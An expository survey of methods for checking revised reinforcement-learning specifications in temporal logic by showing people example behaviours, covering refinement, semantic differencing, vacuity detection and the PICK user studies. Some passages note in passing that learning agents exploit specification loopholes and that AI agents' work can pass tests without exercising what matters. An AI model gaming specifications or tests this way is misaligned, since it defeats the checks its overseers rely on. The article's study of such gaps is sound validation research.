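# Checking revised task specifications by showing people examples of allowed and forbidden behaviour

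## Specifications, revisions and example behaviours

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error how to act in its surroundings. Its designers have to tell the learning algorithm what counts as success. Most use a reward function, which returns a number after each action. Some instead use a specification, a formal rule that classifies every possible behaviour of the agent as allowed or forbidden. The idea comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to describe and check hardware and software. Researchers in that field have studied languages for expressing rules about time for nearly fifty years.

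Designers rarely keep a specification as they first wrote it. They tighten it after watching a robot misbehave, or a program rewrites it because training has stalled. Someone must then check that the new version still means what people intended. Reading the formula is an unreliable check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found in *STL* that people often misjudge what a formula permits. Another way is to show people specific behaviours that the new specification allows, ones that it forbids, and ones on which the old and new versions disagree. Researchers differ over which behaviours to show and how much to trust people's judgements of them.

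### Traces and the rules that sort them

A trace is one complete behaviour, written as a sequence of states over time. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a trajectory and usually record the actions as well. For example, if a robot spends each of three steps in one of four places (a corridor, a charger, a goal or a hazard), then "corridor, charger, goal" is one trace and "hazard, hazard, hazard" is another. Four choices at each of three steps give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible traces, fewer than in any real task.

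A specification is a yes-or-no function on trajectories. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, define it as φ: Z → {true, false}, where Z is the set of all trajectories, and write ζ ⊨ φ when the trajectory ζ satisfies φ. Learning means finding a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that maximises the probability of satisfying φ. This definition does not rank satisfying trajectories, so a robot that goes straight to the goal and one that takes a long detour do equally well unless the specification restricts detours.

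Rewards are the standard tool for specifying tasks, but Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function has to both define the task and guide the agent towards it during training. Some tasks also do not fit an ordinary reward. Their example is going from a place s to a place t and back again. Halfway along the path, the right reward depends on whether the agent is outbound or returning. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot take that into account, but a rule about whole traces can.

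The best-known language for such rules is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false at each step ("the robot is at the charger"), and combine them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators about time. The version for finite traces goes by the name LTLf. Its operators have these meanings at a step i of a trace, following the definitions in Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*:

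- X φ ("next"): there is a step i + 1, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step j, either i itself or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at step i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds at step i and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The rule "reach the goal, never enter the hazard" is written F goal ∧ G ¬hazard. Of the 64 traces, 27 never enter the hazard. Of those 27, 8 never reach the goal, so the rule allows the other 19.

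The "until" operator needs the most care. The formula ¬goal U charger requires the robot to visit the charger at some point and to stay away from the goal before then, but it does not require the robot ever to reach the goal. Similarly, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a longer pattern for visiting a, b and c in order, (¬c U b) ∧ (¬b U a), which a robot can satisfy by visiting only a and b. Adding F c makes the visit to c mandatory.

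A formula's meaning can also depend on whether traces are finite or infinite. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that, on infinite traces, makes a condition hold at every other step. No finite trace satisfies it, because the condition must hold again two steps after each occurrence, and a finite trace ends. Moving a formula from a tool that uses infinite traces to one that uses finite traces can therefore make a sensible requirement impossible to satisfy.

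Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to continuous signals and explicit time limits. A designer can write that the distance to the nearest obstacle must stay above a threshold, or that the robot must reach the charger within a given interval. Robustness is a number that measures by how much a trace satisfies or breaks an STL rule.

SpectRL is a smaller language, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built for training agents. It has four constructs:

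- achieve b: the trace reaches some state where the condition b is true.
- φ ensuring b: the trace satisfies φ, and b is true in every state along the way.
- φ₁; φ₂: the trace splits into two consecutive pieces, of which the first satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: the trace satisfies at least one of the two.

SpectRL's running example is a quadcopter that must fly to a point q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p, without hitting a building O or running out of battery. The task is written as "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)". A compiler turns this expression into a reward function that gives partial credit for progress, and an ordinary learning algorithm uses that reward to learn the task.

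### Why people and programs revise specifications

Ambadkar and colleagues call a specification coarse when it is correct but useless for learning. In one of their examples, an agent must cross a nine-room building through a middle region, part of which is a trap from which it cannot recover. The rule is logically correct because paths from the middle region to the goal exist. But an agent that learns from it has no reason to avoid the trap and keeps ending up there. A stricter rule that excludes the trap from the region fixes the problem.

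Ambiguity is a different fault, and it starts before anyone writes a formula. The instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places, has two readings. The strict reading forbids the agent from being at AP2 before its first visit to AP1. The loose reading allows an early visit to AP2, as long as the agent later goes to AP1 and then stays at AP2. Saha and colleagues found this problem in two datasets used to test translation from English into temporal logic. They removed 60 pairs of sentence and formula, 31.08% of the total, because the two readings differed. The answer key had consistently used the loose reading. They argue that the strict one is the better default, because a writer who includes the word "first" presumably means something by it. That seems a good guess about writers in general, but a particular writer may still have meant the loose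 reading.

Specifications also have loopholes. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes one that a language model wrote for a program returning the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the common elements to be in the result. Requiring an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both inputs closes the loophole. Learning agents are good at finding such loopholes because they search for whatever scores well. *SCALAR* (2026) lists avoiding unintended behaviour among the main difficulties in writing reward functions for long tasks, and the same difficulty applies to specifications.

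Programs now write many of these revisions. AutoSpec, built by Ambadkar and colleagues, runs without user intervention. When a policy satisfies its specification too rarely, AutoSpec finds the part of the specification that causes the failures and tightens it, for instance by shrinking a target region or adding a waypoint. NeuroSTAR has several language models write candidate formulas for the same English text. It then computes traces on which the candidates disagree, has those traces judged against the text, and sends the result back to the models for another round.

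Reward functions are revised in similar loops. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes a reward function, a short training run tests it, and the model rewrites it using a diagnosis of the failure. *MLREF* (2026) keeps a pool of reusable reward modules, merges the ones that worked and rolls back after a failure. A reward function returns a number rather than a yes or no, so it is not a specification in the sense used here, but it too is revised repeatedly in response to training results. A revision that makes the agent succeed more often therefore looks like progress, even if it has changed the task without anyone noticing.

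### Refinement, and the four groups

Some revisions can only make a specification stricter, and these have a name. A new specification ψ refines an old one φ if every trace that satisfies ψ also satisfies φ:

(ζ ⊨ ψ) ⟹ (ζ ⊨ φ), for every trace ζ.

A specification ψ refines φ when the traces that ψ allows are a subset of those that φ allows. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all of AutoSpec's revisions are refinements, so an agent that meets the revised specification also meets the original. A refinement in this sense is not necessarily an improvement, because a specification that forbids every trace refines all others.

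Now suppose the operator wants the robot to recharge first, and adds "and visit the charger before any visit to the goal" to the old rule. In LTLf the new rule is F goal ∧ G ¬hazard ∧ (¬goal U charger). Adding a requirement with "and" can never allow a new trace, so this is a refinement. The new rule allows 6 traces. In three of them, the robot visits the charger at the first step, the goal at the second, and anywhere but the hazard at the third. In the other three, it reaches the goal only at the last step, after at least one step at the charger. The revision forbids the other 13 of the 19 traces the old rule allowed: 9 in which the robot starts at the goal, 3 in which it goes from the corridor to the goal and then anywhere but the hazard, and the single trace "corridor, corridor, goal".

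Any revision, whether or not it is a refinement, sorts all traces into four groups in this way, and a logical query picks out each group. The last column of the table shows the result of a mistaken revision, in which a person or program rewrites the rule as "never enter the hazard, and visit the charger before any visit to the goal" and drops "reach the goal" because it seems implied.

| Group | Query | Charger clause added | Same, with "reach the goal" lost |
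|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by both | old ∧ new | 6 | 6 |
| Newly forbidden | old ∧ ¬new | 13 | 13 |
| Newly allowed | ¬old ∧ new | 0 | 7 |
| Forbidden by both | ¬old ∧ ¬new | 45 | 38 |

The 7 newly allowed traces are those in which the robot avoids the hazard, spends at least one step at the charger and never goes to the goal. A robot that goes to the charger and stays there now satisfies its specification. The first two rows contain the same traces for both revisions, so a reviewer who saw examples only from those rows could look at all 19 without noticing the mistake.

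A satisfying example, or witness, is a trace that a specification allows, and a violating example, or counterexample, is a trace that it forbids. A distinguishing example is a trace that one version of the specification allows and the other forbids.

A program can find a member of a group without listing all the traces, of which there are usually infinitely many. It first compiles each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace one step at a time and finishes in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. It then runs the two automata side by side, so that each combined state is a pair. To find a newly forbidden trace, it looks for a pair in which the old automaton accepts and the new one does not. The searches for the other groups differ only in which pairs they look for. A breadth-first search from the starting pair finds a shortest example. If the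 search visits every reachable pair without finding a match, this proves that the group contains no traces of any length.

Roy and Huang look for pairs in which exactly one machine accepts, so one query catches both newly forbidden and newly allowed traces. They prove that the search finds no such pair exactly when the two formulas are equivalent. Their program avoids building the machines in full by rewriting both formulas, after each step of a trace, into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For example, suppose the formulas are a U b and F b. If neither a nor b holds at the first step, a U b becomes false and F b stays the same. If b then holds at the second step, F b becomes true, and this two-step trace distinguishes the formulas. In the worst case, the number of pairs can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas, but the search builds only the pairs it reaches.

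In the charging robot example, such a query can catch a difference of one trace in 64. Someone revising the rule in SpectRL would probably write "(achieve charger; achieve goal) ensuring avoid hazard". Under the semantics that Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues set out, this allows 7 traces, one more than the operator wanted. The extra trace is "goal, charger, goal". It is allowed because sequencing requires only that the trace split into a piece that visits the charger and a later piece that visits the goal, even if the robot has already visited the goal before the charger. Sequencing in SpectRL therefore builds in the loose reading of "first" seen earlier. To allow only the intended 6 traces, the reviser has to write "((achieve charger ensuring avoid goal); achieve goal) ensuring avoid hazard".

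Some logically possible traces are physically impossible. If the charger fills the only doorway to the goal and the robot starts outside, the robot cannot reach the goal without passing the charger. All 13 newly forbidden traces are then physically impossible, and the revision changes nothing in that environment. Roy and Huang add a model of the environment to the search so that it follows only moves that are possible there. Two formulas that differ only on impossible traces then count as equivalent relative to that environment. This result depends on having a complete model. If a program only samples possible traces and finds no difference, a difference may still exist.

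How the two versions relate depends on whether the newly allowed and newly forbidden groups are empty. If both are empty, the versions are equivalent. If only the newly allowed group is empty, the new version is a strict refinement; if only the newly forbidden group is empty, it is a pure loosening. If neither is empty, the versions are incomparable. In *ADDiff*, Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe (2014) applied this classification to activity diagrams (flowcharts of a work process) by computing the difference between two versions in each direction.

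One of their examples is a company's hiring procedure. The second version gave every employee a key card and was incomparable with the first. It allowed a new employee to be assigned to a project before having a card to enter the building. The third version fixed this, and the comparison showed that it refined the second by removing the trace with the cardless assignment. In another example, a designer replaced a duplicated block of steps with a loop. Both differences were empty, so the edit had changed the drawing but not the process. Comparing the text of two versions would not have revealed any of this, because the size of an edit does not show how much it changes the meaning.

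### Validation and verification

Everything so far is mechanical, but no query can settle whether the 13 newly forbidden traces should be forbidden. In nine of them, the robot is at the goal from the first step. The operator may want the robot to charge first even then, or may never have thought of the case.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification matches what people intended. The specification serves as a fixed standard for verification, but Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on correctness in validation, because the intention exists only in the user's head.

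A specification can therefore pass verification and still fail validation. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 machine-written specifications for Java programs, all of which had passed a verifier. Of these, 25.7% had no content, so any program would satisfy them. Many others held on correct runs but also accepted wrong outputs. The tool Houdini had the highest pass rate of any method, but at most 2% of its specifications met the study's threshold for adequacy.

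*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) notes that a faithful specification allows exactly the behaviours that the requirement allows, so a faulty program should fail against it. If a faulty program passes, the specification is either too weak or reproduces the program's fault. Similarly, if a trained agent's policy satisfies its specification in 99% of runs, that is good evidence that the training worked but very little evidence that the specification is faithful.

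Some researchers try to validate specifications without asking people. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats machine-written specifications as untrusted. It has a program express the same task in two structurally different formal languages, then tests whether the two versions agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both versions can contain the same misreading of the original request.

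Siu and colleagues could define validity exactly because their task was a game of capture the flag. A specification was valid if and only if every plan satisfying it won the game for the blue team. A single allowed plan that loses therefore makes a specification invalid, and the rules of the game determine which plans lose. Rules that complete seldom exist for a robot in a warehouse or a car on a public road, so a person has to judge whether they can accept an allowed behaviour.

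## The case for judging behaviours instead of formulas

The argument for showing people behaviours instead of formulas is that judging a behaviour and reading a formula require different knowledge. To read a formula, people must know the logic and imagine all the traces it covers, but to decide whether a robot may drive past the goal on its way to the charger, they only need to know what they want. A program could therefore handle the logic and leave people to accept or reject the behaviours it shows them.

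### How people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) started work on *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research colloquium. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. The team ran four rounds of surveys over two years. They began by having 90 students on a logic course write and answer questions, which gave them a list of likely misconceptions. They tested this list on 57 students from the next year's course and on 29 researchers, mostly in formal methods, who had used or studied LTL. Finally, 11 more students talked through their answers, which helped the team tell slips from real misunderstandings.

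Participants in the last three rounds wrote formulas from English descriptions, described formulas in English, and decided whether a trace satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, talking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
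| Describe a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Check a trace against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The bottom row counts only answers in which the team identified a misconception, so it may understate the errors. Writing formulas was the hardest task for every group, and a person revising a specification has to do it.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a rule such as "if the red light is on, the blue light is on" applies only to the first step of the trace. Participants also misunderstood the "until" operator in two ways. Many believed that x U y holds if x stays true forever and y never happens. On the trace questions, 29 answers from the 57 students and 9 from the 11 students who talked aloud showed this belief. Others thought that x has to become false once y is true, as English often suggests. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman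 and colleagues give the example of a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. A listener expects the motor to stop there, but the LTL operator lets it keep running.

Even researchers had trouble with "the red light is on in exactly one state". Four of their answers made the same kind of mistake, such as writing F (red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step. It also lets red be on earlier, so it allows the trace "red, off, red, then off forever". A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). The two formulas look about equally plausible, but anyone who saw that trace would notice that the light came on twice.

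*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports the same order of difficulty in five further surveys. At a research symposium on finite-trace logics, 34% of the formulas people wrote were wrong, compared with 20% of their descriptions and 8% of their answers about traces. For students who had not yet attended a lecture on LTL, the figures were 66%, 48% and 27%. The questions in each category differed, so the exact gaps mean little, but checking traces was the easiest task in every survey.

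These trace questions are harder than a reviewer's task in one way. Participants had to understand a formula before they could compare a trace with it, so misunderstanding "until" led many of them to the wrong answer. Someone validating a specification compares the trace with their own intention and need not see the formula. The trace questions are easier in another way, because a formula gives every trace a definite answer and a person's intention may not.

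### How a program finds an example

To show people behaviours, a program first has to find some. The search in the previous section looked for finite traces on which two formulas differ. Many LTL tools work with infinite traces instead, and for a single specification φ they find an example as follows:

1. Take φ to get a satisfying example, or ¬φ to get a violating one.
2. Compile that formula into an automaton. An infinite trace has no last step at which to accept, so the usual machine, called a Büchi automaton, accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.
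3. Run the automaton side by side with a model of the environment, which lists the possible states of the world and the possible moves between them. Each combined state is again a pair.
4. Search for an accepting pair that is reachable from the start and from which a path leads back to the same pair.
5. Return the path to that pair as a finite prefix, and the path back as a loop that repeats forever.

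If the number of pairs is finite and some trace is accepted, then a trace of this shape is accepted too. An accepted run visits accepting pairs infinitely often, so it visits one of them twice, and the part between those visits can serve as the loop.

Suppose the charging robot starts in the corridor, between the hazard and the charger, which again fills the only doorway to the goal. At each step the robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring place. Its rule is F goal ∧ G ¬hazard. The automaton for this rule needs two states, "goal not yet reached" and "goal reached", and the second is accepting. It has no transition for a step at the hazard. The search returns "corridor, charger, then goal forever" as a satisfying example.

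To produce a violating example, the program negates the rule, which gives G ¬goal ∨ F hazard. The simplest result is "corridor forever". This trace needs its loop, because a robot that has waited in the corridor for a thousand steps could still go to the goal. A trace that begins "corridor, hazard" can end in any loop, because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation.

The same methods can handle finite traces. *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*, a page in the manual for the temporal logic toolkit Spot, explains how to add a proposition called "alive" that starts true and eventually becomes false forever. Spot rewrites the formula so that everything has to happen while "alive" is true, and the finite trace ends when "alive" becomes false.

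Here too, a program can choose the shortest example, as the method in *Generating Counterexamples for Model Checking by Transformation* (2016) does. Short traces are easier to judge but often the least informative. "Corridor forever" is a correct example of a violation, but a reviewer learns from it only that the robot must eventually do something.

STL needs other methods because its signals are continuous. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) turns the rule and a simple model of the system into linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns include the times at which parts of the rule switch between true and false. A standard solver then looks for values that meet all the constraints. If no such values exist, or time runs out, it returns the closest trace it has found.

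Such programs can also contain errors. *STLSat* (2026) replaces an earlier procedure for deciding whether any trace satisfies an STL formula, after two people who worked on both discovered that the earlier one gave wrong verdicts for some formulas. The paper proves the new procedure correct for STL with bounded time and discrete steps. Wrongly reporting that no example exists is more dangerous than giving a wrong example, because there is no trace to check, whereas a program can easily catch a wrong example by evaluating the formula on it.

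### Why the program needs a model of the environment

Without the map of the corridor, the simplest example that satisfies the robot's rule would be "goal forever", in which the robot starts at its goal and stays there. This example is logically valid, but the operator would learn nothing about the task from it.

Sato and some of his colleagues ran into the problem while translating ISO 34502, a safety standard for automated driving, into STL. One of their formulas describes a near collision, in which a car comes too close to the car in front within nine seconds and stays too close for at least one second. Their first examples were unrealistic. In some, one car jumped past the other instantly, and in others it drove far above the speed limit. The team added constraints to keep the rear car behind the front one and both cars at normal speeds. They also required the rear car to accelerate until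 the danger occurred, because an example could otherwise contain eight seconds of uneventful driving, which bored the people watching the animation.

The constraints on position and speed describe the world and are not part of the rule. Sato and colleagues point out that they are unnecessary when using the formula to monitor recorded driving, since real cars already satisfy them.

In *Exemplifying parametric timed specifications over signals with bounded behavior*, André, Waga and colleagues (2022) have the user write one automaton for the specification and a separate one for each signal, which limits how fast that signal can change. For instance, a speed might be allowed to alternate between slow and rapid growth but not to jump. The program runs all the automata together and looks for runs that reach an accepting state. It follows different paths through the combined automaton to produce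 examples that differ substantially from each other. It also produces violating examples that respect the same limits. André and colleagues want examples of both kinds close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden, since a wildly wrong signal does little to show where that boundary lies.

Sato and colleagues recommend a simple model that permits everything any real vehicle might do, and some impossible things too. This seems safer than using a model that is too strict, which would leave out real behaviours without the reviewer having any way to notice. Impossible behaviours waste some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer can recognise and dismiss them.

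### STL Debugger

The work on the driving standard also shows how a single behaviour can expose a bad specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a browser tool that the team used to write the formulas. The tool computes whether a signal satisfies a formula and by what margin. Its exemplification function produces a signal that satisfies a given formula, and the user can plot or animate that signal.

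All 24 formulas in the project depend on a definition of when one vehicle endangers another, and the team's first definition was too loose. The exemplification function quickly produced a satisfying signal in which the two vehicles were too far apart to matter to each other. This example made the fault obvious to a team that was experienced with logic and already had the formula in front of them. They replaced the definition with one based on the distance a following car needs to brake safely if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The tool can also produce examples that distinguish an edited formula from the original.

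Satisfying examples can only reveal that a rule allows too much. The same project had a rule that allowed too little, which the team found by running the formulas on drone recordings of German motorways. The formulas matched 74.2% of the 32,398 recorded encounters in which danger arose. The team had followed the standard in treating "acceleration" as a difference in speed between two vehicles. When they also counted a vehicle that was speeding up, and relaxed the rules about which vehicle is ahead, the share rose to 96.1%. The encounters the original formulas missed were violating examples, so a reviewer who looked only at satisfying examples would never have seen them.

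### Examples that satisfy a rule for the wrong reason

The rule "whenever someone makes a request, a reply follows", or G (request → F reply), holds on any trace with no requests, even if the system cannot reply at all. Logicians say that the rule then holds vacuously. Hardware engineers called this antecedent failure, because the "if" part of the rule never comes true.

People reading a formula can overlook the case where its condition is never met. Greenman and colleagues gave survey participants a formula of the form "whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after". Several participants described it as a light that blinks forever, but the formula also holds if the light never comes on. The team suggested that participants might have avoided the mistake if the question had also asked them for one satisfying and one violating trace.

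A vacuous example, in which the rule's condition never arises, is a problem because it looks acceptable. Suppose the operator adds the rule "whenever the battery is low, go to the charger", and the program shows a robot with a full battery driving to the goal. The operator approves the example but learns nothing about what happens when the battery is low. If the model of the environment leaves out the battery running down, every example will be vacuous.

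Programs detect the problem by replacing part of the formula. Replacing F reply with "false" turns the rule into G (request → false), which is equivalent to G ¬request. Any trace that satisfies this stricter formula satisfies the original rule without needing a reply. Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* as a search for properties that can be strengthened without failing. Such a property often indicates a mistake in the property itself, the system or the model of its environment.

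The same replacement produces a useful example. The program searches for a trace that satisfies the original formula and violates the stricter one:

G (request → F reply) ∧ F request.

Every trace that satisfies this contains at least one request and a reply after it (or at the same step, which F also allows). Researchers call such a trace an interesting witness. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, restates the result that an ordinary model checker (a program that checks whether a system satisfies a formula) can find one. The user asks the model checker to prove that no interesting witness exists, and the counterexample it returns is the witness. If it finds no counterexample, either the environment never produces a request or no possible behaviour can answer one. A rule with several conditions may need a separate witness for each, because a single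 trace can satisfy one part non-vacuously and another vacuously.

Model checkers have long returned a counterexample when a property fails, but most gave no example when it held, as Kupferman and Vardi noted in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. They argued that people should suspect an error even when the check succeeds. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) extends the idea to properties that fail vacuously, where the counterexample may also be uninformative. For STL, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a debugger that warns users about vacuous or redundant parts of a formula before they test a system. The debugger also checks recorded signals for vacuity, because some problems appear only when the formula and the system are considered together.

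Commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as a standard step, but according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the software that runs AI agents has nothing comparable. A developer usually writes a command or a set of tests that an agent's work must pass, and no tool warns the developer if the work passes without exercising the part that matters.

### PICK

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues used a tool called PICK to test whether people make better decisions when they judge behaviours. A user describes a specification in English, and a language model writes about four candidates by default. PICK then shows the user pairs of examples on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each example or marks it "unsure". This continues until one candidate or none is left.

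PICK works for any formal language in which a program can combine expressions with "and" and "not", decide whether two expressions are equivalent, and generate examples reasonably fast. The team built versions for LTL, regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of text strings), and access-control policies (rules for who may do what with which documents or machines).

The user's judgements are counted as votes on the candidates. If the user accepts an example, the candidates that allow it get an upvote and those that forbid it get a downvote. If the user rejects an example, the candidates that allow it get a downvote, but those that forbid it get no upvote. This prevents a candidate from winning merely because the user disliked the others. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and a winner needs at least one upvote. An answer of "unsure" doesn't affect the votes.

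In the team's worked example, a user wants a regular expression for Unix file paths, and the model has written four candidates, R1 to R4.

| String shown | User's answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | up | down | down | up |
| ../a/ | accept | down | up | down | up |
| /a | accept | up | down | down | up |
| // | reject | down | – | – | – |

The second string eliminates R3, the third eliminates R2 and the fourth eliminates R1, so the user has chosen R4 without reading any of the candidates.

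PICK requires two downvotes to eliminate a candidate because people make mistakes. In pilot studies, one downvote was enough, and large shares of participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two reduced these shares by 27% on average. If two candidates differ on only one example, PICK lowers the threshold, since a second downvote would be impossible.

The examples also need to be chosen with care. The string "10-10-2012" may be enough to distinguish two date patterns logically, but unlike "22-04-2012", it doesn't show the user whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore supplements the examples it computes with others from the language model, and lets users write their own.

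Users who are unhappy with all the candidates can reword their request, and PICK applies their earlier judgements to the new candidates. Reusing judgements is the most useful feature for revising specifications, because a judgement about a behaviour stays valid when the formula changes. An operator who once rejected a behaviour in which the robot waits at the charger forever would not have to notice the same fault again in a later version.

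#### What the user studies found

The team recruited people with programming experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For regular expressions and access-control policies, they compared three groups of 50. One group saw only a list of candidates and chose from it. The other two judged examples in PICK, one with the list visible and one without it. The table shows the share of participants who got each problem right.

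| Problem | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression: words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Regular expression: times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Regular expression: dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Regular expression: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access control: accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access control: grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
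| Access control: technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both groups that judged examples did better on every problem. The improvement was statistically significant for both groups on the a-and-b words, the dates and the accounting policy, and for one group on the times and the grading policy. Showing the list alongside the examples made no significant difference.

The a-and-b problem shows what people miss when they only read. Words had to have at least two letters, with a "b" in every even position. In the list-only group, 19 of the 50 people chose the most common wrong answer, which accepts only words of even length. A short word like "aba" makes the mistake easy to see, because it follows the rule but has an odd number of letters.

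The dates problem tested whether people would notice that none of the candidates was right. In the list-only group, 26% noticed. Among those who judged examples, 70% did with the list visible and 66% without it. Even among the 13 people in the list-only group who said they regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both this problem and the a-and-b problem right.

These figures probably overstate how well people detect a missing answer. In the access-control study every problem had a correct candidate, but participants who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to eliminate all the candidates. Some of those who seemed to notice that no date pattern was right may have just rejected too much. Prasad and colleagues argue that eliminating every candidate is better than keeping a wrong one, because a user with no answer knows something is wrong, while a user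 with a slightly wrong policy may not find out for a long time. That is reasonable when the user can easily try again, but people will also learn to ignore a tool that often rejects correct specifications.

For LTL, the team took three problems from the two earlier studies of misconceptions and used formulas written by participants in those studies as the candidates. Fifty people, who did not need to know LTL, judged pictures of traces and never saw a formula. They reached the correct formula in 56% of cases (84 of 150), compared with 43% and 44% for participants with LTL training in the earlier studies. The largest gain was on "the red light is on in exactly one state", where the odds of a correct answer were about six times as high. The differences on the other two problems were not statistically significant.

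This comparison somewhat favours PICK, because the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, whereas the novices chose among three, seven or nine candidates, one of which was always correct. It is still striking that people could pick out the right formula in a language they could not read. But 44% of the attempts failed, even though the problems involved only three coloured lights.

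The work required was moderate. The median participant judged 13 examples for the problem with nine candidates, 10 for the problem with seven and 8 for the problem with three. Those who reached the correct answer needed 14, 16 and 8, respectively. The examples were also small, often just a few states. Prasad and colleagues did not build a version for SQL, the standard language for database queries, partly because people can judge a query's result only by comparing it with the whole database. Judging behaviours is easier than reading formulas only if each behaviour is simple enough to understand.

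#### Why better models would not settle the matter

Prasad and colleagues argue that such checks will still be needed even if language models improve until they write correct formulas every time, because many requests have no single correct answer. Someone who asks for a pattern that matches the countries of North America may or may not want the Caribbean included. Someone who asks for "dates" has not said which order or formats to accept. Better models will produce fewer obviously bad candidates, so users will spend their time on edge cases and on choosing between reasonable readings. A very good model might infer the right reading from context or prompt the user to clarify. Prompting the user relies on their judgement, as PICK does, and a concrete example is often the clearest way to put the question.

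They also point out that generating a specification removes a safeguard. In verification, a mistake in either the system or the specification can show up as a conflict between the two. When a program generates a formula directly from a description, there is no independent statement to check the formula against, so a mistake in the description carries over into the formula. People's judgements about examples of behaviour provide such a statement. The argument applies equally to older programs that derive formulas without a language model, and to programs that tighten a robot's rule after a failed training run.

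## The case for showing only what the revision changed

PICK helped users choose between formulas for a request that nobody had formalised before. A reviewer of a revised specification has the advantage of an earlier version, which people may have used long enough to trust. One view is that the reviewer needs to see only the traces on which the old and new versions disagree.

Suppose the old version gives the right verdict on every trace where the two versions agree. If the reviewer then finds that the new version is right wherever they disagree, the new version is right on every trace. The reviewer needs to trust the old version only on the traces where the revision didn't change the verdict. The old version can be wrong on the others, and presumably is wrong on some, since someone chose to revise it.

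Showing only the traces whose verdict changed can save the reviewer a lot of work. Adding the charger clause to the charging robot's rule changes the verdict on 13 of the 64 traces, so the reviewer can skip the other 51. If the reviser also accidentally drops "reach the goal", the verdict changes on 20 traces, and 7 of them show a robot that never reaches the goal.

### Semantic differencing

Most tools for comparing two versions of a document compare their text or structure. Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe (2010), in *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing*, argued for comparing their meanings too. They define the difference between two models e₁ and e₂ as

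diff(e₁, e₂) = {s : s ∈ sem(e₁) and s ∉ sem(e₂)},

where sem(e) is the set of everything that e allows. They call the members of this set diff witnesses. The order matters: for specifications, diff(old, new) contains the newly forbidden traces and diff(new, old) the newly allowed ones.

One of their examples is a class diagram, which shows the kinds of object in a system and how they relate. A review had found that a company's diagram let an employee have more than two tasks and did not treat managers as employees. The engineers corrected both faults. One witness, which only the old diagram allowed, was an employee with too many tasks, so that correction had worked. Another, which only the new diagram allowed, was a manager who managed themselves. Nobody had asked for that, and Maoz and colleagues suggest that the engineers check it with an expert on the company. It follows from two sensible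 edits, but a list of those edits would not have shown it.

A small difference can also be reassuring. In a fourth version of the hiring procedure described earlier, the designers changed how the company hires external employees. They did this by moving a junction that internal hiring also uses in the diagram. The comparison returned a single trace, about an external employee, so the internal procedure had not changed.

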